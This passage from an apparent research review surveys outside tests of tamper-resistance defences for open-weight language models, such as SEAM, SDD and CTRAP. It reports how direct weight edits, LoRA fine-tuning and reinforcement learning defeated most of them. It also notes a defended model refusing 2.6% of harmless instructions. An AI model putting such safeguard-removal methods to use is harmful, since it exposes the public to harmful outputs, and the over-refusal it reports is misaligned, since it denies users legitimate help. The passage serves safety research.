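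They also showed that an attacker may not need fine-tuning. Editing a model's weights directly, without training, can make it mostly stop refusing. Such an edit doesn't follow the harmful gradient, so it doesn't trigger the trap. On BeaverTails, it raised the share of questions that the SEAM model answered harmfully from 2% to 73%. The 73% counts a question if any of 96 variants of the edit produced a harmful answer, but a single variant chosen in advance still reached 58%. After one such edit, the model's MMLU score fell only from 63.0 to 61.5.

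Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their appendix. In their test, a similar edit succeeded 98% of the time on the SEAM model and 99% on the original, so the harmful knowledge must have survived SEAM's unlearning term. Training the SEAM model on 500 more varied refusals cut the success rate to 36%. Kuo and colleagues instead simulated the edit during training. In one comparison, this lowered the edit's success rate against SEAM from 98% to 78% but left the model just as vulnerable to fine-tuning.

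SDD has done no better in outside tests. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt it with its default settings and attacked it with full access to the weights, using their search over 40 trials per attack. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, its average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. All the attacked models had kept at least 90% of their MMLU-Pro scores. The SDD paper had argued that harmful fine-tuning would also reduce general ability, but the search regularly found settings where it didn't.

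Zloczower and colleagues ran longer attacks on six defences, including CTRAP and SDD. They used LoRA and varied only the learning rate and the length of training. Harmfulness on the same scale rose by an average of 0.37 between release and the end of the attack. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended with harmfulness scores within 0.013 of the undefended model's. In some runs, the model became harmful only as it lost general ability, which for CTRAP and SDD would mean the defence was working as designed. The experiments didn't include SEAM.

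CTRAP and SEAM also gave little protection against harmful reinforcement learning in experiments by Feng and colleagues, who developed a rival defense, Token Buncher. No one appears to have tested Token Buncher independently.

There is little outside evidence on SOPHON, and it comes mainly from the benchmark of image classifiers discussed earlier. The original SOPHON paper gives better evidence that longer fine-tuning defeats the method. In its longer runs, two optimisers eventually restored much of the blocked accuracy.

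None of the inventors appears to have published a reply to these outside tests. A reply could help explain why SEAM's two mixed-data results differ so much. Testing the inventors' own model with the longer attack would show whether the extra training or the rebuilt defence caused the difference.

### The attacker's other options

Even a defence that survived all of this would protect only one model. Hossain and colleagues attacked ordinary open models with 7 to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In the worst case for each, harmfulness reached between 0.86 and 0.90 with little loss of ability. Larger models were no harder to alter, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 in a preliminary test. Someone who can't break a protected model of 8 billion weights can therefore download an unprotected one of similar strength, or a much stronger one.

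As Henderson and colleagues argued in 2023, protection is most useful on a model clearly better than every unprotected alternative. Protecting such a model would lower its quality somewhat and so reduce that advantage. The SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B that Kuo and colleagues trained scored 63.0% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the original, and wrongly refused 2.6% of harmless instructions, compared with 0.1%. When Hossain and colleagues tested a TAR model published by the method's inventors, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

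No major developer is known to have released an open-weight model with SOPHON, SEAM, CTRAP, SDD or Token Buncher built in. The five defended models that Hossain and colleagues could download ready-made were all variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, published by the researchers who had invented the defences.
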